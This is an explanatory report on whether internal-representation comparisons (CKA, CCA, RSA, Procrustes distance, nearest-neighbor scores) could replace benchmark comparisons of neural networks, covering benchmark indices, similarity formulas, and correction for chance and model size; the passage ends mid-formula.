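# Comparing the Capabilities of Neural Networks Through Their Internal Representations

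## What a benchmark comparison provides and what an internal one must match

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does well on examples. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on networks that developers trained to predict text, while other networks label photographs or transcribe speech. Because nobody writes the rules a network follows, nobody can tell what it is able to do by reading its code. People who want to know which of two networks is better therefore test both, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule used for every model.

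In a smaller body of work, researchers instead record what happens inside each network as it processes an input, then search the recordings for similarities, shared parts or signs of capability. Whether such measurements could replace benchmarks depends on what benchmarks provide and how well they provide it.

Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers produced by the layer before it and computes new ones, called its activations. Width is the number of activations per layer, and depth is the number of layers. Suppose a researcher feeds 1,000 sentences to a network of width 4,096 and records the activations at layer 20. The layer's representation of the sentences is then a table with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same general form, a matrix with one row per input and one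 column per dimension. A language model computes a separate set of activations for every word or fragment of a word, so to get one row per sentence, the researcher has to decide whether to keep the last set or average them all.

The rest of this report also distinguishes a model's capability, which is what it can do on a kind of task, from its score, which is what it got on one test. The two can easily differ. A model that is good at algebra can score badly if the test has an awkward answer format, and one that is poor at algebra can score well if the questions were in its training data.

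### What makes benchmark scores comparable

Suppose two models answer the same 500 multiple-choice questions, and one gets 400 right and the other 350. Their scores are comparable because both models answered the same questions and one rule decides which answers are correct. More right answers are better, so the scores have a direction, and they share a scale, on which the models get 80% and 70%. With four options per question, blind guessing gives a baseline of about 25%.

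A benchmark comparison requires only the models' answers, so outsiders can compare two networks even if one is twice as wide as the other, comes from a different company and has secret weights.

However, a single benchmark no longer separates the best models once they all score near 100%, and a model from three years ago may never have been run on the tests used today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index has 41 component benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale.

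It borrows from Item Response Theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs as capability rises past that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

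| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, while another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Solving the formula for capability gives 150 for both models. (In practice, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.) A statistical fit estimates the benchmarks' difficulties and the models' capabilities together. It can place them on one scale because some models have taken several of the same benchmarks.

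The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In late November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the index had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The index thus lets outsiders compare two networks whose internals they have never seen.

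There is fairly good evidence that a few numbers can describe much of a model's capability. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* analyzed how the scores of 77 openly available models varied together across eight benchmarks. One direction, roughly an average of all eight tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Three directions accounted for about 97%, with the second leaning towards mathematics and code and the third towards programming. The exact shares should not be assumed to hold for the models of 2026, because the study used base models without later instruction training and tests that are now old. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which a single difficulty value cannot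 express. It therefore gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one.

Epoch AI concedes other weaknesses. The index is affected by any flaws in its benchmarks and by developers optimizing for particular tests, which seems to be more common among models with downloadable weights. A highly specialized model may get a low value despite being excellent in its own field. And because the values are estimated jointly, a model's value can shift when new results for other models arrive.

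### One model, two scores

Giving every model the same test is also harder than it looks. ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the ARC Prize Foundation's series, puts a model into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The model has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then win without wasting moves. Humans can solve all of the games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one test setup and 70.3% with another.

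ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier model in the same line, compares the same weights under two software setups. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, as OpenAI designed the model to work. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard interface and 99.9% with the adapter. The amount of reasoning the testers allowed made a large difference only with the standard interface, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort levels, compared with 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

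The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. On the standard interface, Faisal reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results* table, GPT-6.2 scores 100.00% and Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%. Those appear to be adapter scores, since the table's 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon agrees with the 97.5% that Faisal reports for that model with an adapter (it scored 49.8% without one). Which model is better at ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether the question is about the model on a neutral interface or the model as its maker intends people to use it. ARC Prize regards both as fair questions and now publishes both results, labelled.

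So benchmarks are a flawed standard, and an internal comparison need not be perfect to compete with them. But their flaws are visible, because anyone can see that the two setups differ and argue about which one to trust.

### The appeal of looking inside, and the difficulty

A benchmark needs an answer key, and for the hardest tasks a good key is expensive or does not exist. A researcher can compare activations without one, by running any collection of text or images through two networks and comparing the resulting matrices. That would be useful where several models now score close to 100% on the same test, since their scores reveal little about how their capabilities differ.

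A model's internals might also explain its score. *AI Measurement Science* argues that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds, where it fails or how far its abilities reach beyond the test. Two models can both get 70% on a set of arithmetic problems even though one has learned a procedure for adding and the other has memorized common sums. Their answers may look alike, but somebody who could see the different computations behind them would have a much better idea of how each model will do with longer numbers.

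To record activations, a researcher needs access to the network itself, which the companies behind the strongest models do not give to outsiders. A more serious problem would remain even with full access.

The table from the first network has 1,000 rows, one per sentence, and 4,096 columns, one per unit. If a second network of width 2,048 is recorded on the same sentences, row 12 stands for sentence 12 in both tables, but unit 7 in the first network has no counterpart in the second. This would be true even if the widths were equal, because the order of the units is arbitrary. For example, if a tiny network has two hidden units, *a* and *b*, and outputs 2*a* + 3*b*, swapping the units along with the weights that lead into and out of them leaves the output exactly the same for every input. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and training settles on one more or less by accident.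 Lu and colleagues cite work showing that the coordinates of a network's activations change from one training run to the next, while the angles between the activations for different inputs stay stable.

Most measures of representational similarity use that last finding to avoid the coordinate problem. They ignore the columns and compare relations between rows, such as whether sentences 12 and 40 lie close together in both networks. However, these measures don't show which network is more capable.

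A similarity score is symmetric. If network A resembles network B to the degree 0.8, then B resembles A to the same degree, so the score cannot show which network is more capable. Testing ten models on a benchmark gives ten scores that can be ranked, while measuring the similarity between them gives 45 pairwise scores and no ranking. One could rank the models by their resemblance to a strong reference model, but the evidence that the reference is strong would come from a benchmark, and a network that had surpassed it might be marked down for being different. The ranking would make sense only if networks grew more alike as they improved. This prediction is associated with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks trained on different data and objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

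Similar activations also do not settle what those activations represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state that becomes active whenever a dog is in view may also become active when a horse is seen in poor light. Correlation alone cannot determine whether the state represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses, and two networks that share the pattern share the ambiguity. Landau and Keren think the answer has to come from how the rest of the system uses the state, which means tracing what happens downstream. Their target is a philosophical claim about models and reality, but the same problem arises for anyone who wants to conclude from matching activations that two models know the same thing.

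Researchers compare networks internally in three broad ways. They compute similarity scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which summarize in one number how similar two representations are. They look for particular features or circuits in one network, such as a direction in the activations that responds to French text or a group of components that copies a repeated word, and check whether another network has them too. They also look for internal quantities that predict performance, often using a probe, which is a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations.

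To replace a benchmark, any of these would have to meet four requirements:

1. A common procedure. Researchers must take the same measurement on every network, with the same inputs and with a rule for choosing the layer that still makes sense when the depths differ. "Layer 20" is no use for a network with 12 layers. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a warning of how much can hang on choices of this sort.

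2. A meaningful zero. Somebody has to know what value the measurement would give if there were nothing to find. A multiple-choice test has its guessing rate. The ECI has no natural zero, but two familiar models fix its scale. A raw similarity of 0.6 comes with neither, and until someone works out how alike two unrelated networks would look, it could be high or low.

3. A direction. More of the quantity must go with more capability, and that has to be demonstrated on models whose capability is known by other means. At least at the start, those other means will be benchmarks.

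4. The same meaning in every model compared. If a score of 0.6 between two narrow networks reflects a real likeness and 0.6 between two wide ones is what chance would produce, the two numbers do not belong in one ranking. The same goes for parts: a feature that researchers label "dog" in two networks has to track dogs in both, including in bad light.

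## Computing a similarity score between two models

To score the similarity of two models, a researcher picks a set of inputs, turns each input into one row of activations per model, picks the layers to compare, centers the columns and applies a formula. Each of these steps can change the result.

### From two networks to two tables

Both models have to process the same inputs, or at least matched ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared language models with image models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the image to one model and the caption to the other, and treated each pair as one row. A score describes the models only on the inputs used. Two language models might organize news articles similarly but Python code quite differently, and a comparison using only news would not show the difference.

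The number of inputs also affects the score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recomputed similarity scores with different numbers of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Scores from most versions of CKA stabilized by 10,000 images, but a version that depends mainly on inputs lying very close together needed 30,000. Large input sets use a lot of memory because the plain calculation stores the activations for the whole dataset at once. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) avoids this by estimating CKA from small batches.

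Huh and colleagues got one row per caption from a language model by averaging over all the caption's tokens (words or word fragments). When they kept only the last token, they found no strong sign of similarity between language and image models. Another option is to make every token its own row, which requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks, and got 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences.

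Since nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, Huh and colleagues computed the score for every pair of layers and reported the highest. This treats both models alike, but the score needs a correction because deeper models get more chances at a high score by luck, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, produce a few activations far larger than the rest. Huh and colleagues cut off values above the 95th percentile so that these would not dominate the distances between inputs.

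Centering means subtracting each column's average from its entries. Suppose a feature in one model takes the values 11, 11, 9, 9 on four inputs, and a feature in another model takes the values 11, 9, 11, 9. The features are unrelated, since the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the other. But because all eight values are close to 10, the CKA formula without centering would give 0.98 out of 1. Subtracting the averages leaves (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the score drops to 0.

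### Linear CKA

Let *X* and *Y* be the centered tables for the two models, each with *n* rows and one column per unit. Because the columns of *X* don't correspond to those of *Y*, Kornblith and colleagues first compare the inputs with each other within each model.

Multiplying rows *i* and *j* of *X* entry by entry and adding up the products gives a number that is large and positive if the model gives inputs *i* and *j* similar activations, and negative if it gives them opposite ones. Doing this for every pair of inputs produces a table, *K* = *XX*ᵀ. The same steps give *L* = *YY*ᵀ for the other model. Both tables have *n* rows and *n* columns, and their entries correspond. For example, entry (12, 40) is about sentences 12 and 40 in both.

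To compare *K* with *L*, multiply the matching entries and add everything up:

Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ = tr(*XX*ᵀ*YY*ᵀ) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖²

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The total is high when pairs of inputs that are alike for one model are alike for the other. It also grows with the size of the activations, so the last step divides by the size of each table:

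CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between the two models' similarity tables, treating each table as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1. The kernel is the rule for scoring how alike two inputs are. When the kernel is the dot product, the measure is called linear CKA and equals the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s. The main alternative is the RBF kernel, under which similarity decreases with distance at a rate the researcher sets.

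Rotating the activation space does not change linear CKA. If *Q* is a rotation, then (*XQ*)(*XQ*)ᵀ = *XQQ*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ, so the table of similarities stays the same. Reordering the units is a special case, so their arbitrary order does not affect the score. Overall rescaling does not change the score either, because multiplying every activation by 5 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the formula by 25.

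Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is sensitive to unequal rescaling, in which some features grow and others don't. Some earlier researchers thought a measure should ignore such changes, since the next layer can undo them by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues disagreed, partly because a measure with that much tolerance gives the same result for every network that has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 1,000 sentences and widths of 4,096 and 2,048, such a measure would usually report a perfect match between any two networks. They also point out that scale matters in training, and that networks trained from different random starting weights tend to agree on which directions in their activations are large. That seems a good reason to count scale when asking whether two networks learned in the same way, but a weaker one when asking whether they hold the same information.

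### A four-input example

Consider four inputs and two features, *a* = (1, 1, −1, −1) and *b* = (1, −1, 1, −1). Model A has only feature *a*. Model C has both *a* and *b*, so it has everything A has and something more. The similarity tables have only four kinds of entry:

| Pair of inputs | Model A | Model C | Model C, *b* tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input with itself | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | −8 |
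| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | −1 | −2 | −10 |

Each kind fills four of the table's 16 cells. Multiplying A's entries by C's and adding up the products gives 4 × (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) = 16. The size of A's table is √16 = 4, and C's is √32 ≈ 5.66, so CKA is 16 / (4 × 5.66) ≈ 0.71.

Because the score is symmetric, it does not show that C holds more.

Multiplying *b* by 3 inside model C leaves the sum of products at 4 × (10 − 8 − 8 + 10) = 16 but raises the size of C's table to √1312 ≈ 36.2, so CKA falls to 0.11. Model C has lost no information, since its first column is still exactly *a* and a probe could read *a* from it without error. The score fell because a feature's influence on the table grows with the square of its size, and *b* now has nine times the influence of *a*.

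*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that CKA between two identical representations can fall to √(*k*/*P*) or below when one of them gets a large amount of irrelevant noise spread over many units. Here *k* is the number of dimensions in the shared part and *P* is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, √(*k*/*P*) is 0.1.

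Small changes, however, barely lower CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how instructions placed before a conversation alter a language model's activations, proves that the drop in CKA shrinks with the square of the change, so a change one tenth as large lowers CKA by about one hundredth as much. The study counts a layer as altered when its CKA with the unprompted model falls below 0.95. In the four-input example, changing A's feature from *a* to *a* + 0.2*b* gives a CKA of 0.96, so a shift a fifth as large as the feature would not count as altering the layer.

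### Other measures

CKA is one of about three dozen measures that Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) catalogue in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Four other families of measures come up often.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a weighted sum of one model's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The score stays the same under any invertible linear change to the activations, including unequal rescaling, a property Kornblith and colleagues objected to. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions in which activations vary least, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for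 more of one model's raw activations.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience, where researchers had to compare brain recordings with no matching neurons. Like CKA, it builds an input-by-input table for each system. It then correlates the two tables, usually by rank, so that only the order of the similarities matters. What else RSA ignores depends on the measure used to fill in the tables. Distances between rows stay the same when a representation is rotated, but correlations between rows can change. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives this sensitivity to rotation as the main practical difference from CKA.

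**Procrustes distance** is the gap that remains between two models' activations after one set is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. Rotating either set doesn't change the distance, but rescaling does, unless the researcher first scales both sets to the same size. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance is a true distance, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.

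**The mutual *k*-nearest-neighbor score** lists, for each input, the *k* inputs whose activations lie closest to it in each model. The score is the share of the list that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs:

score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*S*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *S*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*

If four of a sentence's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both models, that sentence contributes 0.4. Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10 with about 1,000 inputs. The score ignores how far away the neighbors are, their order within the list, and any inputs outside it. Huh and colleagues considered this an advantage, since the exact distance between a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

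The four-input example shows how differently these measures can treat the same pair of models:

| Measure | What it ignores | A and C | A and C, *b* tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall rescaling | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| CCA (average correlation) | Any invertible linear change | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | Rotation, overall rescaling, the weakest directions | 1 | 1 |
| RSA (distances, rank correlation) | Rotation, overall rescaling, everything but order | 0.5 | 0 |
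| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | Rotation | 2 | 6 |
| Mutual nearest neighbor (*k* = 1) | Everything but which input is nearest | Undefined (tie) | 0 |

CCA finds *a* in both models and gives a perfect score of 1, even though C has an extra feature. SVCCA gives the same score until *b* is ten times its original size. At that point *b* alone accounts for just over 99% of C's variance, so SVCCA discards *a* and the score drops to 0.

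Linear regression, another measure in the survey, can show which model holds more information. It predicts one model's activations from the other's and reports the share of variance explained. Predicting A from C gives 1, while predicting C from A gives 0.5, or 0.1 with *b* tripled. Unless the researcher tests the prediction on fresh inputs, linear regression fails in the same case as CCA: when there are more units than inputs, the fit is perfect whatever the networks have learned.

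### The layer-matching test of 2019

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a way to choose between similarity measures without first deciding what similarity should mean. They train several networks with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they use the measure to find the most similar layer in another. A sensible measure should pick the layer in the same position.

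They ran this on ten small convolutional networks they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would be right about 11% of the time. They also ran it on ten transformers they had trained to translate English into German, recording the activations at four points within each sublayer.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers (lowest to highest of the four points) |
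|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% to 95.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% to 83.7% |
| CCA (average squared correlation) | 10.6% | 87.8% to 95.3% |
| SVCCA (average squared correlation) | 15.1% | 84.7% to 90.8% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0% to 96.1% |

CKA is best known for its results on convolutional networks, but the transformer results are more relevant to language models. All the measures passed the transformer test, and CKA had no clear advantage. One likely reason is that the test had 75,804 rows, far more than a layer has units, so CCA did not have too few inputs.

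Linear CKA's accuracy ranged from 74% to 96% on the same transformers and sentences, depending only on where in the sublayer the researchers took the activations. Reporting "the CKA at layer 20" therefore omits a detail that can affect the measure's accuracy.

CKA proved useful for comparing networks of different depths. When Kornblith and colleagues made their image networks deeper, the new layers seemed, based on CKA scores, to fit between the old ones. This gives some support to matching layers by relative position, such as halfway through, at least for networks of similar design. But the test checks only whether a measure can recognize networks that are nearly copies of each other, so it does not establish what a score of 0.6 means for two models from different companies.

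### Moving CKA without changing the network

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) examines how much CKA can change while a network's behavior stays the same.

They first proved that linear CKA between a set of activations and a copy of it falls when some of the copy's points are moved far in one direction. As the distance grows, the score approaches a limit that is usually small, and smaller still when either the moved or the unmoved group has few points. Moving a single point is enough, because its entries come to dominate the copy's similarity table and the thousands of unmoved points hardly affect the score. Yet the shift has no effect on the next layer of the network if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement.

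They then tried it on a real network, using its last hidden layer and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They moved all the points in one category in a direction that kept the categories just as separable. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's point had a similar effect, but the point had to move much farther.

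In one experiment, they retrained a network to keep its original outputs while making the CKA scores between its own layers match a chosen pattern. The original network was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% for a version whose layers were all similar by CKA and 85.4% for one whose layers were as dissimilar as possible. They also produced networks whose grids of CKA scores formed pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one retrained network, they found that the scores had changed because the representations of some inputs from a single category had moved far in one direction, much as in the proof.

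High CKA scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with an untrained one and with one trained on random labels, which could only memorize. CKA was high in the early layers in both comparisons, although the filters in those layers looked nothing alike. They also cite Ding and colleagues, who removed the weaker directions from a network's activations and found that CKA barely changed even when a probe's accuracy fell a lot.

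Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that some of these changes may not come up in many applications. That seems fair when a researcher compares networks she trained herself, but it is less reassuring for commercial models, because nobody outside the company controls their training. If CKA scores affected a model's ranking, its developer could raise them without improving the model, as can also happen with benchmark scores.

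### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure can also change which model appears closer to a target. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, with electrode recordings from monkeys. On two sets of recordings, the choice of measure affected which networks appeared most similar to the brain data, and whether the networks appeared more or less similar to it than two baselines that the researchers made by altering the recordings. What counted as a good score also varied across measures and datasets.

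Across 78 image models, Huh and colleagues found that most similarity measures gave highly correlated results. But when they first looked for growing similarity between models, CKA showed only a very weak trend, so they switched to the nearest-neighbor score, which showed a clear one. They attributed the difference to CKA counting every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. When they tested this explanation by restricting CKA to near neighbors, the trend between language and image models became clearer as they allowed fewer neighbors. Gröger and colleagues, who corrected for chance, also found that the trend remains with neighbor-based measures and largely disappears with CKA.

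This may mean that models agree about which inputs are close together but not about the overall layout. Another concern is that a researcher with three dozen measures to choose from will usually find one that shows the expected effect. Lu and colleagues recommend CKA for comparisons across architectures and nearest neighbors for local structure. This is a reasonable starting point, but it does not settle which kind of similarity matters for capability. Davari and colleagues advise using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity it captures. Anyone ranking models this way would also have to choose the measure before seeing any results.

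## Correcting the score for chance and model size

The null baseline of a similarity measure is the score that two unrelated networks would get, like the guessing rate on a test. For CKA, this baseline can be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1, depending on the size of the networks and the number of inputs.

### Why unrelated networks score above zero

Suppose two networks produce only noise. Their tables *X* and *Y* each have *n* rows and *d* columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Neither table helps predict the other, so their similarity ought to be 0.

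Linear CKA compares the input-by-input tables *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ. A diagonal entry of *K* compares an input with itself. It is a sum of *d* squares, so it comes out close to *d*. An off-diagonal entry compares two different inputs and is a sum of *d* products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0, with a typical size of √*d*. The sums in the CKA formula are then roughly

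Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ ≈ *nd*²

Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² ≈ Σ *L*ᵢⱼ² ≈ *nd*² + *n*²*d*

Only the *n* diagonal entries contribute to the top line, because the off-diagonal products cancel out. In the bottom line the off-diagonal entries are squared, so they cannot cancel. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*d* + *n*)

Every input is most similar to itself in both networks, and CKA counts that as agreement. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 inputs and a width of 8,192 and got a score of 0.976, the value the formula predicts.

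For networks of different widths, Murphy and colleagues give an approximation that amounts to the geometric mean of the two networks' baselines, with *n* + 1 in place of *n*. By this approximation, two noise networks of widths 4,096 and 2,048 would score about 0.73 on 1,000 sentences.

The mutual nearest-neighbor score has a much lower baseline. If two networks are unrelated, each one's list of an input's *k* nearest neighbors is a random pick from the other *n* − 1 inputs. Each neighbor on one list then has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being on the other, so the expected score is also *k*/(*n* − 1), regardless of the networks' widths.

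| Width of both networks (1,024 inputs) | Linear CKA, unrelated | Linear CKA, true similarity 0.25 | Nearest-neighbor score (*k* = 10), unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The middle column is for noise-like networks that are similar enough to have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. Their score is the baseline plus a quarter of the distance from the baseline to 1. At width 4,096, the baseline is 0.80, so the score is 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.85. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, the score approaches 1 regardless of the true similarity.

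More inputs help, but slowly. To bring the baseline for width 4,096 down to 0.01, a researcher would need about 400,000 of them.

Real activations are less spread out than noise, with most of their variance usually in a few directions. A standard measure of the spread is the participation ratio, γ = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*², where the *λ*s are the variances along the different directions. It equals 1 if all the variance is in one direction and *d* if every direction has the same variance. With unequal variances, the same derivation gives γ in place of *d*, so a layer of width 4,096 with a participation ratio of 100 would have a baseline of 0.09 on 1,024 inputs instead of 0.80. Width gives only an upper limit on the baseline, so the baseline cannot be calculated from a model's published dimensions alone.

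Width still matters in practice. Gröger and colleagues ran two families of image models, whose members differ only in width, on the same 1,024 images. The score a pair had to beat to count as better than chance rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

The chance baseline also depends on the measure. In Gröger and colleagues' tests on noise, Procrustes similarity rose with width much as CKA did, while RSA stayed near zero. Average CCA was highest when the width was close to the number of inputs and lower at smaller or larger widths.

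### Reporting the best of many layers

Searching every pair of layers for the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did, also inflates the score, and the inflation grows with depth. Two 12-layer networks have 144 layer pairs, and two 80-layer networks have 6,400. The highest of 6,400 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

According to Gröger and colleagues, the expected inflation is at most proportional to *σ*√(log *M*), where *M* is the number of layer pairs and *σ* measures how much chance scores vary. The bound holds even though neighboring layers are similar, which makes the effective number of comparisons smaller than *M*.

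For noise, the depth effect is much smaller than the width effect. With 1,024 inputs and a width of 1,024, chance CKA scores vary by only about 0.001 around their average of 0.50, so the highest of 6,400 scores would be less than 0.01 above that average. The depth effect grows when there are fewer inputs. It can also add to the width effect, because the layers of a real network have different baselines and a search over all of them will tend to pick the highest.

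### Calibrating by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline from the activations themselves. To compare two layers, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the score as usual. Call it the observed score.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that, for example, the first model's activations for sentence 12 now sit opposite the second model's activations for sentence 507. Recompute the score.
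3. Repeat step 2 with a fresh shuffle each time. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.
4. Put the observed score and the shuffled scores in one list and sort it from lowest to highest. The critical value *τ* is the entry 95% of the way up, which for 200 shuffles is the 191st of 201.
5. Rescale the observed score *s*:

calibrated score = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*

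Shuffling removes the match between rows but does not change either table's width, participation ratio or extreme activations. The shuffled scores are therefore what two tables with these properties would get by chance. If the original pairing is no different from a random one, the observed score is equally likely to take any position in the list, so the probability that it is among the ten entries above *τ* is at most 10/201, or just under 5%.

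The rescaling undoes the compression in the table above. A perfect score stays at 1, and the score of 0.85 for the noise-like pair with a true similarity of 0.25 becomes about (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

It can also reverse a ranking:

| | Raw score | Critical value | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Pair B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50 |

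Pair A has a slightly higher raw score, but pair B scores clearly higher after calibration, because two networks with nothing in common would still get most of A's score. With 1,024 inputs and noise-like activations, critical values of 0.50 and 0.10 would correspond to pairs of width 1,024 and roughly 114, so this kind of reversal could easily happen when a researcher compares models of different sizes.

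When the reported number is the highest score over all layer pairs, the researcher changes step 2 by applying one shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputing all the scores and recording their maximum. The critical value then comes from the list of these maxima. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between neighboring layers. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because each pair has up to a 5% chance of passing its own threshold by luck. With 144 pairs, about seven could pass this way.

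Gröger and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, where the right answer is known. They drew unrelated representations from a normal distribution and from two distributions with more extreme values, using 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths of 128 to 2,048. Raw scores rose with width, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The method wrongly reported a similarity at most 5% of the time, as intended. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. To test the depth correction, they built pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers and eight times as many units as inputs. The raw maximum and the maximum of separately calibrated scores both rose with the number of layers, but the score stayed flat when they calibrated the maximum itself.

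The method adds little computing time for most measures, because a shuffle only reorders an input-by-input table that the researcher already has. For CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

Every score below the critical value becomes 0, so the method cannot rank weakly similar pairs. The calibrated score also depends on the conventional choice of 95%. Gröger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a p-value with the calibrated score. The p-value is the share of scores in the step 4 list that are at least as high as the observed score.

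### Correcting the formula instead

Since CKA's inflation comes from the diagonals of *K* and *L*, another option is to remove them. Debiased CKA, which Murphy and colleagues recommend, sets both diagonals to zero and replaces ordinary centering with a version adjusted for the missing entries. For *i* ≠ *j*,

*K̃*ᵢⱼ = *K*ᵢⱼ − *R*ᵢ/(*n* − 2) − *R*ⱼ/(*n* − 2) + *T*/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))

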